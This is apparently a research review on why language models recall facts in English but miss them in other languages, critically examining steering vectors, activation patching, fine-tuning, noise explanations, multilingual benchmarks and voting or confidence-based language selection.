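Whether the intervention gives the model a better route to the fact or helps it recognize the task, the fact comes from the weights, so the model already had it. In the second case, though, the problem was that the model didn't recognize the prompt as a question, not that its recall failed, so a clearer prompt might have worked as well as a vector.

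### What one vector can hold

Lu and colleagues steer the model by adding the same recall vector to every question, whether it asks about Thailand's main religion or the colour of a banana. If the model now answers "Buddhism" and "yellow", the vector can't explain why the answers differ. The difference must come from the questions and the weights. Since the questions don't contain the answers, the weights must already have linked Thailand to Buddhism.

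A vector in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, or about 49,000 bits at 16 bits each. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so a vector could in principle encode several thousand answers, and size alone doesn't settle whether it supplied the facts. The method Lu and colleagues used rules out that possibility, because they averaged over hundreds of prompts and nothing trained the later layers to unpack individual answers from the result. This argument would fail for a vector optimised directly on the tested answers.

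Even an averaged vector can raise a score by making common answers more likely, whatever the subject. Seven of Lu and colleagues' ten relations, covering 330 of the 477 facts, draw their answers from short lists (religions, colours, classes of animal, instruments, language families, and the languages of countries and of books). If the most common answer in each relation were correct for a third of its facts, a model that recognised only the relation and always gave that answer would score about 23% on the whole dataset. Such guessing could explain roughly half of the gain in Chinese. Lu and colleagues don't report accuracy for each relation, so the real share could be higher or lower.

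Capitals make a better test because each belongs to one country, so a model can't score well by repeating a popular answer. The shortcut that Wang and colleagues fitted passes a weak version of this test, since it raised Llama 2's accuracy on every relation in KLAR, including capitals. But it also contains a constant that shifts each word's score by the same amount for every question. The jump in BLOOM's score on continents seems to come from such a shift.

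The recall vector can do more than shift scores, because it goes in before the model has looked up the answer.

### Answers that arrive with a patch

Patching has no such protection, because each vector comes from an English run of the same question and may already hold the answer. Ravisankar and colleagues' control with unrelated English items can't rule this out.

An intervention can recover some answers by supplying only their first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let it finish. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It also helped in all seven languages they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in Chinese rose from 17.1% to 35.3%. A patch that only made the first token of 渥太华 (Ottawa)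 more likely in the Chinese run could therefore produce a large recovery rate.

Some of that effect comes from the information in the token itself. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. To measure this, Sok and colleagues also tried wrong starts of the same type that the model found about as likely as the right one, such as "L" for London. If the token were only a hint, the model should continue both with equal confidence. On questions where the right start had not been among the model's own likely candidates, the four models they tested were more confident after the right start in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So the models did recognise some right starts that they wouldn't have produced, though with a preference of this size, they could still have been guessing in many cases.

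Patching would be more convincing if the questions were crossed in a similar way. Fierro and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the last position of an English prompt can hold the relation but not yet the object. A researcher could take the vector at that position from the English question about the capital of France and insert it into the failed Chinese question about Canada. If the model then answered 渥太华 (Ottawa), the patch could not have supplied the city, whereas an answer of Paris would mean that it had. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published this test on failed questions.

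Translation raises a milder version of the problem. The model answers the English question from its own weights, so the fact was certainly in the model, as "English-accessible" already implies. This doesn't show whether the model could have retrieved the fact when asked in Chinese. An outside translator may also supply names, such as Māori, that the model couldn't have translated itself.

### Patches that do more than the network does

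Researchers also disagree about what a successful patch shows about the network, mostly when the method learns which part of a vector to copy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can mislead. One direction in the vector may vary with the country in the question but have no effect on later computation, while another could change the answer but normally stays constant. A learned patch can combine the two, so that information about the country changes the answer through a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use. Not everyone accepts this interpretation.

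Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from an odd result in the literature: a learned part of a vector often changes the output more than the whole vector does. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of the whole vector ≈ effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, Qwen 2.5 0.5B completes a film review with "great" or "terrible". Patching one learned direction of the final vector moved the answer about three times as far as patching the whole vector. The rest of the vector must therefore move the answer the opposite way, by about twice the effect of patching the whole vector. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such directions. When they changed only the training target, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

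Ravisankar and colleagues and Gopal and colleagues copied whole vectors without learning any parameters, so this criticism doesn't apply to their patches. By analogy, it may apply to interventions that researchers tune for effect. Lu and colleagues doubled their recall vector because that setting produced the most right English answers on validation questions, and Sun and colleagues amplified neurons tenfold. Settings like these show what a model can be made to do, which is weaker evidence about what was missing from the failed run. That distinction matters a good deal for diagnosing the failure, though a user may not care, since an answer reached by an unusual pathway can still be right.

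### Retrieval or task recognition?

The recall vector is the case where these distinctions matter most, because its gains are large and its evidence points both ways.

Lu and colleagues found evidence for retrieval when they repeated their test of the English recall heads after adding the vector. Disabling those heads had made almost no difference to failed runs, but disabling them with the vector added lowered performance significantly, so the vector had brought the heads back into use. The vectors also worked on relations that weren't used to build them, so they can't just have stored the typical answers for each relation. Together with the argument about a constant vector, these results make it very likely that many of the recovered answers came from the weights, through mechanisms the model also uses in English.

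But putting five worked examples in the prompt also brought the attention heads back into use. Presumably, anything that gets the model to start answering would involve the heads it uses to answer.

Several other results fit task recognition better. The recall vector also raised accuracy in English, where there was no language barrier to remove. Vectors built separately for each relation did about as well as the shared one, so information about the particular relation seems not to have added much. Giving the model five examples worked better than either kind of vector. Missing facts alone also don't explain why the starting accuracy in Chinese was close to zero. Guessing common religions and colours should have scored far above 2%, so most of the time the model can't have been giving answers of the right kind.

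French is perhaps the most informative case. The French prompts mostly worked, so better task recognition could fix little. French was still well behind English, but the two vectors barely narrowed the gap.

On balance, this evidence suggests that the facts were mostly in the model already and that the vectors mostly got it to answer. Lu and colleagues could test the second claim by adding the vectors to prompts that already contain five worked examples, a combination they don't report. If Chinese accuracy still rose, the vectors would be doing more than marking where an answer should go. Results from Sok and colleagues hint that a signal to answer might not help such prompts by itself. Their English prompts already included five examples, and in checks on Llama 3.1, adding a generic opening with no information about the answer left accuracy unchanged.

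### Gains from training

Fine-tuning can add any number of new facts to a model, so the argument that a constant vector can't supply the missing facts doesn't apply to it. Showing that the model already had the facts depends instead on keeping them out of the training text. Chua and colleagues kept the Harry Potter facts out of theirs, but English scores rose too, so part of the gain probably came from better test-taking.

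Training for agreement between languages is harder to classify. If a method trains on the same questions it later tests, it copies the English answer into the other language, as a late patch does, but permanently. It can't do this for new questions, so the gains that *PolyFact* found on new facts and relations are better evidence that training improved access to facts already in the model. However, most of those gains came from getting the model to give a coherent answer at all.

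Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline may have had another kind of advantage. Their published percentages imply that the number of test questions differs slightly between languages, so they seem to have split each language's questions separately. A fact could then be in the training set in French and in the test set in Chinese. If the splits were random, close to nine in ten of the Chinese test facts would also have been in the training set in at least one other language.

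Such an overlap hardly matters for a vector averaged over 962 prompts, but it could matter a lot for a model fine-tuned for up to 30 passes over the same questions. The overlap might help explain why fine-tuning beat the vectors on new facts from the same relations, but not on relations absent from training.

### Random vectors and facts missed in English

Two controls would distinguish most of these explanations with little extra work. One replaces the intervention with an equally large but meaningless change, and the other takes the vector from a different task or dataset. Kirtane and Huang tried both, though not on stored facts. In mathematics, a random vector produced part of the gain. Moving vectors between tasks also worked to some extent. When both the vectors and the settings came from a different set of mathematics problems, accuracy on MGSM rose by 2.4 points, compared with 4.4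 when both came from MGSM itself, so some of the benefit remains when the intervention uses nothing from the test's own dataset.

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) comes closer, using questions about cultural knowledge to compare language vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across many languages and regions in Qwen 2.5 72B, the effects of the random vectors stayed near zero, while those of the language vectors were somewhat more spread out. But each random effect is an average over four vectors, while each language effect comes from one. Averaging four independent results can halve their spread, so some of the difference would appear even if the language vectors were no better than random ones. It would be fairer to compare single random vectors with single language vectors.

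The other control tests the intervention on facts that the model also gets wrong in English. In the invented example used earlier to define the recovery rate, the intervention corrected 18 of the 35 facts that the model knew only in English, and 1 of the 25 that it had wrong in both languages. This difference favours retrieval. If the intervention had corrected 12 of the 25, better guessing would be the more natural explanation. The difference isn't conclusive, because facts that a model gets right in English are probably also easier to guess.

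No study of the language gap seems to report this comparison, but Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report a similar one in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They checked whether a model stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the rest, or if it answered a direct question placed after the same passage. They then asked about the fact in four ways without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored at least 95% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they answered without thinking.

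Turning on thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it didn't store. We would expect this pattern if thinking mostly helps a model find what it already stores. But reasoning from related facts could also produce some of the pattern, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, and facts that a model doesn't store are presumably harder in other ways. Still, the gains in the studies of steering or fine-tuning would be much easier to interpret if those studies had also separated the facts a model stored from those it didn't.

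### Facts taught in only one language

A model that states a fact in English may also have learned it separately from Chinese text. If a vector then brings out the Chinese answer, even a clean recovery may have retrieved what the model learned in Chinese, with no transfer from English. Only control over the training data can rule this out.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied how often each fact appeared in each language, then fitted a straight line:

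accuracy in A = constant + a · (mentions in A) + b · (mentions in B)

The ratio b/a is how much a mention in the other language is worth relative to one in the language of the question. It averaged 0.9% over the two directions in a small model trained on English and Arabic, and reached 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. Swapping words between languages during pretraining, a method related to mixed-language fine-tuning, raised the small model's ratio only to 2.2%.

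Gaber and colleagues tested two copies of English, giving the second its own set of tokens so that the two languages had the same grammar and words but no tokens in common. Transfer between them was again about zero. It rose to 82.7% when half of each token's initial vector was tied to its twin's in the other copy, but only to 8.6% when a fifth was tied. Different tokens are therefore enough to stop facts from transferring between languages, at least in models with this amount of training.

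Results from ordinary languages point in the same direction. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) took an English model and continued its training on Persian text from which selected facts had been removed. Its test questions included plausible wrong answers, so that shallow cues would help less. Only a small fraction of what the model had learned in English carried over to Persian, and facts related to Persian culture or places carried over least.

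Outcomes can also vary between similar models. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), small models learned invented facts in artificial languages. Only some eventually answered every question correctly in the language that had lacked the fact. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities.

These results seem at odds with ECLeKTic, where the best models transfer most of their facts across languages. Scale and much longer training may account for some of the difference, and so may facts that reached the commercial models in several languages without anyone noticing. The low scores show only that asking in the other language doesn't elicit the facts, which may still be retrievable in some other way. A model of this kind would be ideal for testing a recall vector. If the vector made the model answer in Arabic about a company that exists only in its English training text, retrieval across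 languages would be the only earlier explanation that fits. None of these studies appears to have tried this.

### Is the gap only noise?

Piratla and colleagues offer an account on which little needs recovering. On their view, a model usually has the same preferences among answers in both languages, but its answers in the less familiar language scatter more. They write the probabilities as:

P(answer) = softmax(α · z)

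z holds the model's preferences, and α sets how strongly they affect the probabilities. Suppose in English the model gives Ottawa 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 99 other cities. Halving α cuts Ottawa to 50% and gives every other city about half a percent. A single sampled answer is then wrong half the time. But Ottawa is still about a hundred times as likely as any other city, so it will nearly always win a vote among ten samples.

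An error of this kind is "unbiased". It is "biased" if another answer, such as Toronto, has become the most likely one, in which case voting makes the model give that wrong answer more consistently. To tell the two apart, Piratla and colleagues combined more of a model's sampled answers, which narrowed the gap between languages. They estimate that about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic are unbiased, and about 95% on the mixed-language MMLU exam. When a model was very confident in the source language, the gap almost disappeared.

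Those percentages overstate the case. They are shares of all questions, including those with no gap to explain. On MMLU, the estimate is roughly the share of questions on which the voted answers agree, so a model that rarely erred in either version would score high whatever the cause of its few errors. On ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues average the answers over all eleven other languages before comparing them with the source language, so a bias in Japanese can partly cancel a different one in German. A more useful figure would be the share of *missed* facts that a vote recovers in each language, which could be well below 90%.

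The theory also makes a prediction that fails for smaller models. Changing α can't change which answer is most likely, so a model that always gives its most likely answer should show no language gap. Lu and colleagues scored only the top token, and Llama 3.2 3B still did far worse in Chinese than in English. Alternative spellings seem unlikely to explain a gap of that size, although a model picks tokens and not whole answers, so a right answer with several spellings may split its probability and rank below a wrong one. Noise may account for many misses in GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro but few in a model with 3 billion parameters.

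An appendix to the same study suggests that trouble recognizing names could cause this noise. When Piratla and colleagues kept the rest of the question in the other language but restored the names to their original form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. If a name is ambiguous to a model, the model would spread probability over many answers, which looks like noise from outside. In another experiment, adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised transfer scores in all five models tested, from 23.7 to 35.7 for DeepSeek-R1. Piratla and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise, but each translation also spells the name in another way, so better name recognition would explain it just as well.

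Whatever causes the model's answers to vary, every intervention should have to do better than picking the most common answer from repeated samples. If Ottawa is already the most common answer in ten Chinese samples, a vector that changes the answer to Ottawa has only made the model give that answer more consistently.

### Knowledge that sampling never reveals

However, repeated sampling can miss facts that a model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 English questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal vectors whether a proposed answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

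The classifier's training makes this more convincing, because the right answers in its training data were ones the model gave readily, while the wrong ones came from looser sampling. A classifier that had only learned to spot easy answers would have ranked answers the model never produced low. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which a right answer ranks above a wrong one. By that measure, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on the model's outputs, with a difference of 57% in Gemma 2 9B but only 14% in Llama 3 8B.

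The classifier that Gopal and colleagues trained on pairs of names is a small multilingual counterpart. A larger version could test where recovered facts come from. Before any intervention, a researcher would give the model the Chinese question followed by Ottawa, and then by Toronto, and see which the classifier prefers. If it consistently preferred the right city on facts left out of its training, that would be good evidence that the model held the fact while processing Chinese. The test would still show only that the model can recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing it.

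### Eliciting latent knowledge

Alignment researchers call a broader version of this problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true when its ordinary output says something else. The language gap is an unusually convenient case because researchers can use the model's English answer to check whether it has the fact, apart from lucky guesses. With a reference answer alone, they could confirm that Ottawa is right but not that the model has that fact. Most other settings offer no equivalent of the English answer.

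This makes missed facts a useful test case. A researcher could train a classifier on facts that a model states in Chinese, apply it to facts that the model states only in English, and count how often it picks the right answer. Cases are harder when people don't know the answer and the model never gives it in any form. Nobody could then sort questions into those the model can answer and those it can't, so there would be no equivalent of the control that uses facts missed in English.

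The case is also easy because the model has not learned to withhold the fact. When it wrongly answers "Toronto" in Chinese, it may have misread a name or treated the prompt as an unfinished sentence, and nothing in it counteracts the intervention. A model that had learned to withhold facts would be different, because its training might have changed its internal states as well as its output. Interventions that help a model recognize the task would be of little use there, since the model would already have understood the question.

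## When is the English answer the wrong one to recover?

The recovery rate counts only facts that a model gets right in English, but a model can also be right in another language and wrong in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but failed in English, Hindi and Swahili. The reverse happened with Llama 3 70B, which placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi confused the name with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil.

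### A benchmark of country facts

The benchmark has about 800 questions in each of 13 languages, or roughly 10,000 in all. They ask which country a city, artist, politician, landmark or festival belongs to. Each language is paired with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya. Let a be the error rate when the question is in the language of the country that is the answer, and n the error rate in the other languages, both as fractions. Aggarwal and colleagues then define two scores:

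factual recall = 3/2 · [1 / (a + n + 1) − 1/3]

knowledge transferability = 2 · [1 / (|a − n| + 1) − 1/2]

Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the overall score, X-FaKT. All 14 open models made significantly more errors outside the country's own language. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Errors in the country's language | Errors in other languages | Factual recall | Transferability | X-FaKT |
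|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 0.835 | 0.862 | 0.848 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.0% | 22.3% | 0.677 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0% | 45.8% | 0.463 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.7% | 66.0% | 0.247 | 0.524 | 0.336 |

The transferability score depends only on the difference between the two error rates, so a model that was always wrong would score a perfect 1. Llama 3.2 1B scores higher than Gemma 2 2B even though both of its error rates are higher.

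Guessing may also partly explain the low error rates in the country's own language. A model that answered every Arabic question with "Saudi Arabia", every Japanese one with "Japan" and so on would make no errors in the first column and be wrong every time in the second. Counting how often models wrongly name the country of the query language would show how much guessing affects the rates. The comparison also doesn't isolate English, because the second column averages over twelve languages for each country.

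Diskind and colleagues' results for questions asked in English are better evidence that other languages can also help a model recover facts it misses in English. On CLIKE, accuracy was 66.5% when they asked directly, 72.6% when the model reasoned in English first, and 75.5% when it considered where the fact came from and then chose a language. On ECLeKTic, the same three figures were 44.5%, 49.2% and 56.2%. Accuracy was therefore about 3 points higher on CLIKE and 7 points higher on ECLeKTic when the model could use another language than when it reasoned in English.

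### Positive and negative transfer

If English is sometimes wrong, an intervention that makes a model's answers more like its English ones can spread errors as well as facts. Lim and colleagues measure the two effects separately. From language A to language B:

positive transfer = questions right in both / questions right in A

negative transfer = questions with the same wrong answer in both / questions wrong in A

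A model that guessed at random among four options would score about 0.25 on both measures. Averaged over all language pairs in mMMLU, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.66 and 0.44, so it gave many of the same wrong answers across languages, as well as many of the same right ones.

Take an invented model and ten questions about Japanese history. It gets four right in both English and Japanese, one right only in English and two right only in Japanese. It gets the other three wrong in both, once with the same wrong answer. The table compares two interventions, one that copies every English answer into Japanese and one that carries over only the right ones:

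| | Before | Every English answer copied | Only right English answers carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in Japanese | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Same answer in both languages | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Positive transfer from English | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Negative transfer from English | 1/5 | 5/5 | 1/5 |

Copying every English answer into Japanese gives perfect consistency and positive transfer, but it makes the model less accurate in Japanese. The damage is visible in negative transfer and in the breakage rate (two of six). Lim and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they steered Qwen 2.5 32B toward English.

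### What there is to recover

When a question has only one right answer, recovery means getting the model to give that answer in every language, whichever language it comes from. In one of Diskind and colleagues' examples, an Italian question asks where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. When the model translated the question into English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, perhaps because that is the best-known Argentine university. When it chose Spanish instead, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

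Other questions have several valid answers, such as the nationality of people with dual nationality in Manev's study. These cases have no error to correct, though a user might want the model to mention both nationalities. If a dataset lists only one, a switch between the two would count as a recovery or a breakage, depending on which one it lists.

It isn't always obvious whether a question belongs in this group. Diskind and colleagues also describe a question about the missing ingredient in Gloriao, a Portuguese drink of burnt sugar, boiled water and spirits. The correct answer in the dataset is coffee. The model answered lemon zest through English and coffee through Portuguese. But in the Portuguese run it also wrote that the recipe often includes "coffee or lemon peel", so the English answer may not have been entirely wrong.

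Finally, the answer can depend on the place the speaker has in mind. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses the question "What is the emergency number?", to which 911 is the right answer only in some countries. Qi and colleagues ask whether to leave a tip in a restaurant, and the usual answer is yes in the United States and no in Japan. A model may give the American answer to such questions even when it has learned the local one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's answer in Japanese is that pumpkins are orange, but it changes to green when the question mentions Japan.

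Recovery in such cases means getting the model to use what it knows about the right place. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much this could help by comparing English questions that named the user's country with questions in the local language that didn't. Models usually scored more than 10 points higher on the English questions, and the largest gap was 68 points, for one small model in Bengali. Some of that gap must reflect weak Bengali, since the questions differed in language as well as in whether they named the country. But adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, narrowed the gap dramatically, so the lack of a cue about the country seems to explain much of it.

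The language of a question is a poor guide to where the user is. A Spanish speaker could be in Madrid, Mexico City or Miami, and a Japanese speaker in New York who needs an ambulance should call 911. When the answer depends on location, asking users where they are is safer than any change to the model's internal state.

### Is English the more accurate route?

Lu and colleagues call the English-centred recall mechanism the reliable one, and good evidence supports this for general knowledge. In most cases in Lim and colleagues' logit-lens readings, the English answer options identified the right answer more accurately and more steadily across layers than the options in the query language. On CLIKE, going through English raised accuracy on Japanese questions from 39.3% to 67.2%.

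English can have an advantage even on local facts. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 questions that native speakers had written in Nigerian languages about Nigerian population and health statistics. The models averaged 20% accuracy in English and 11% in Yorùbá. On the same English questions about the United States or the United Kingdom, they averaged about 50%, so they seem to lack most of the Nigerian facts in every language, and those facts can't be recovered.

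Asking for the answer in English while leaving the question in a Nigerian language changed accuracy by less than 2 points, but putting the question into English as well raised it by 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues left the question in Yorùbá, so they go a little too far in concluding that a model that fails in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, argue that such comparisons mix two things, how well a model handles a language and how well that language gives access to local knowledge. They gave about 80 models questions specific to 13 countries or regions, along with general questions, all in both English and the local language. They estimated each model's ability with a formula from educational testing:

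probability of a right answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

For each set of questions, the difference was calculated as ability in the local language minus ability in English. On general questions it was always negative and averaged −0.79. A difference of that size would lower a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% in English to 31% in the local language. On local questions the average was +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French, but about −0.27 for Telugu and Nepali. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, mostly did better in the local language on these questions.

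Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the general difference from the local one. The result favoured the local language in 98% of cases, which they interpret as better access to knowledge, hidden by the model's weaker skills in that language. But translation could produce the same pattern. The general questions were translated from English and the local ones from the local language, so if translation makes questions a little harder, it lowers the local language's score on the general questions and the English score on the local ones. The subtraction adds these two effects together. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't exclude one. The uncorrected results for Chinese, French and the commercial models are more useful to someone choosing a language, because they show which language gave more right answers.

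Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that moving a model toward English can worsen its answers about local customs. They applied four alignment methods to Gemma 3 12B and tested it in six languages on general knowledge (Global-MMLU) and everyday local customs (BLEnD), with country names removed from the customs questions. All four methods raised average accuracy on general knowledge and lowered it on customs. CLO, which trains the model on preferences between answers in different languages, gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on customs. Steering toward English gained only 0.3 points on general knowledge. As training went on, the three methods that change the weights also made the model more likely to pick American or British answers to questions in other languages.

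Some of the lost local knowledge was still in the model. When Han and colleagues pushed the model toward English at layer 20 and toward the local culture at layer 28, both scores improved compared with pushing toward English alone. They also had to choose a country to represent each language and picked Spain for Spanish, so a Mexican user might not consider every change in the Spanish answers a loss.

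Qi and colleagues found less harm. After consistency training, their models showed no systematic loss on a multiple-choice test of regional facts and only small losses in open-ended answers outside English. But the multiple-choice test had only 125 questions, so a loss like CLO's 3.4 points would be about four questions in each language.

Qi and colleagues also found that treating English as the reference can lower accuracy on general questions. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer its English answers, its accuracy on the common-sense test X-CSQA fell by 13.4 points. Training with DCO, which lets each language influence the others, raised it by 5.2 points. They attribute the loss to the test's single-letter answers, which give this kind of training little content to learn from, so the loss may reflect the training method more than the quality of the English answers.

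### Voting across languages

One way to avoid assuming that English is right is to ask the question in several languages and take the most common answer. In their work on CALM, Wang and colleagues found that a vote across English, Chinese and French was more accurate than any of the three alone, though only modestly. Diskind and colleagues tested larger votes:

| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
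| Direct question in the query language | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Through English | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| One language, chosen after considering the fact's origin | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| Vote across all the languages | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Thirteen such choices, then combined | 75.0% | 59.3% |
| At least one right answer across all the languages | 86.3% | 79.3% |

A single well-chosen language does almost as well as a vote across all of them, with a small fraction of the compute. The last row is an upper bound that no real method could be expected to reach, because with so many attempts some answers will be right by luck. The gap to that bound is still large, especially on ECLeKTic, where the right answer may appear in only one or two languages and lose the vote. Diskind and colleagues tried a rule that gives weight to minority answers, but it scored only 54.0%, within the margin of error of the ordinary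 vote.

The model has to answer in each language separately, because when it answered in several languages within one reply, it kept its first answer 99% of the time.

*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) reports that accuracy did not grow with the number of languages in a vote, and that a random combination of languages did worse than asking repeatedly in English or paraphrasing the question. Negative transfer may explain this, because voting works best when the answers contain different mistakes, and a model often makes the same mistakes in several languages. The study also found that models asked to judge between the answers favored those in widely used languages, even when those answers were wrong.

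A vote across languages would be useless for a question about emergency numbers, however accurate the model was, because it would give every user the number of whichever region had the most languages in the vote.

### Choosing by confidence

Another option is to use the language in which the model is most confident. Aggarwal and colleagues propose a similar idea, "calibrated multilingualism", in which a model would identify the language where it is reliable and draw on it automatically. DCO already does something like this during training by favouring the language in which the model is more confident.

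Comparing a model's confidence across languages works only if the same confidence level implies the same accuracy in each language, and often it doesn't. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds that Llama 3's average confidence in English was within 2.5 points of its accuracy, and that the model was 23.8 points more confident when right than when wrong. Calibration was worse in most other languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models answering trivia questions in Hindi and Amharic did not hedge more as their accuracy fell.

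If a model is overconfident in Hindi, a wrong Hindi answer could override a right English one. If it is underconfident in Hindi, it would nearly always choose English, bringing back the assumption the method was supposed to avoid. Adjusting confidence separately for each language should help, and *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites evidence that multilingual examples can partly correct these confidence errors. But the adjustment requires questions with known answers in each language, including some about local facts, because a model's confidence on translated American trivia may be a poor predictor of its reliability on Nigerian health statistics.
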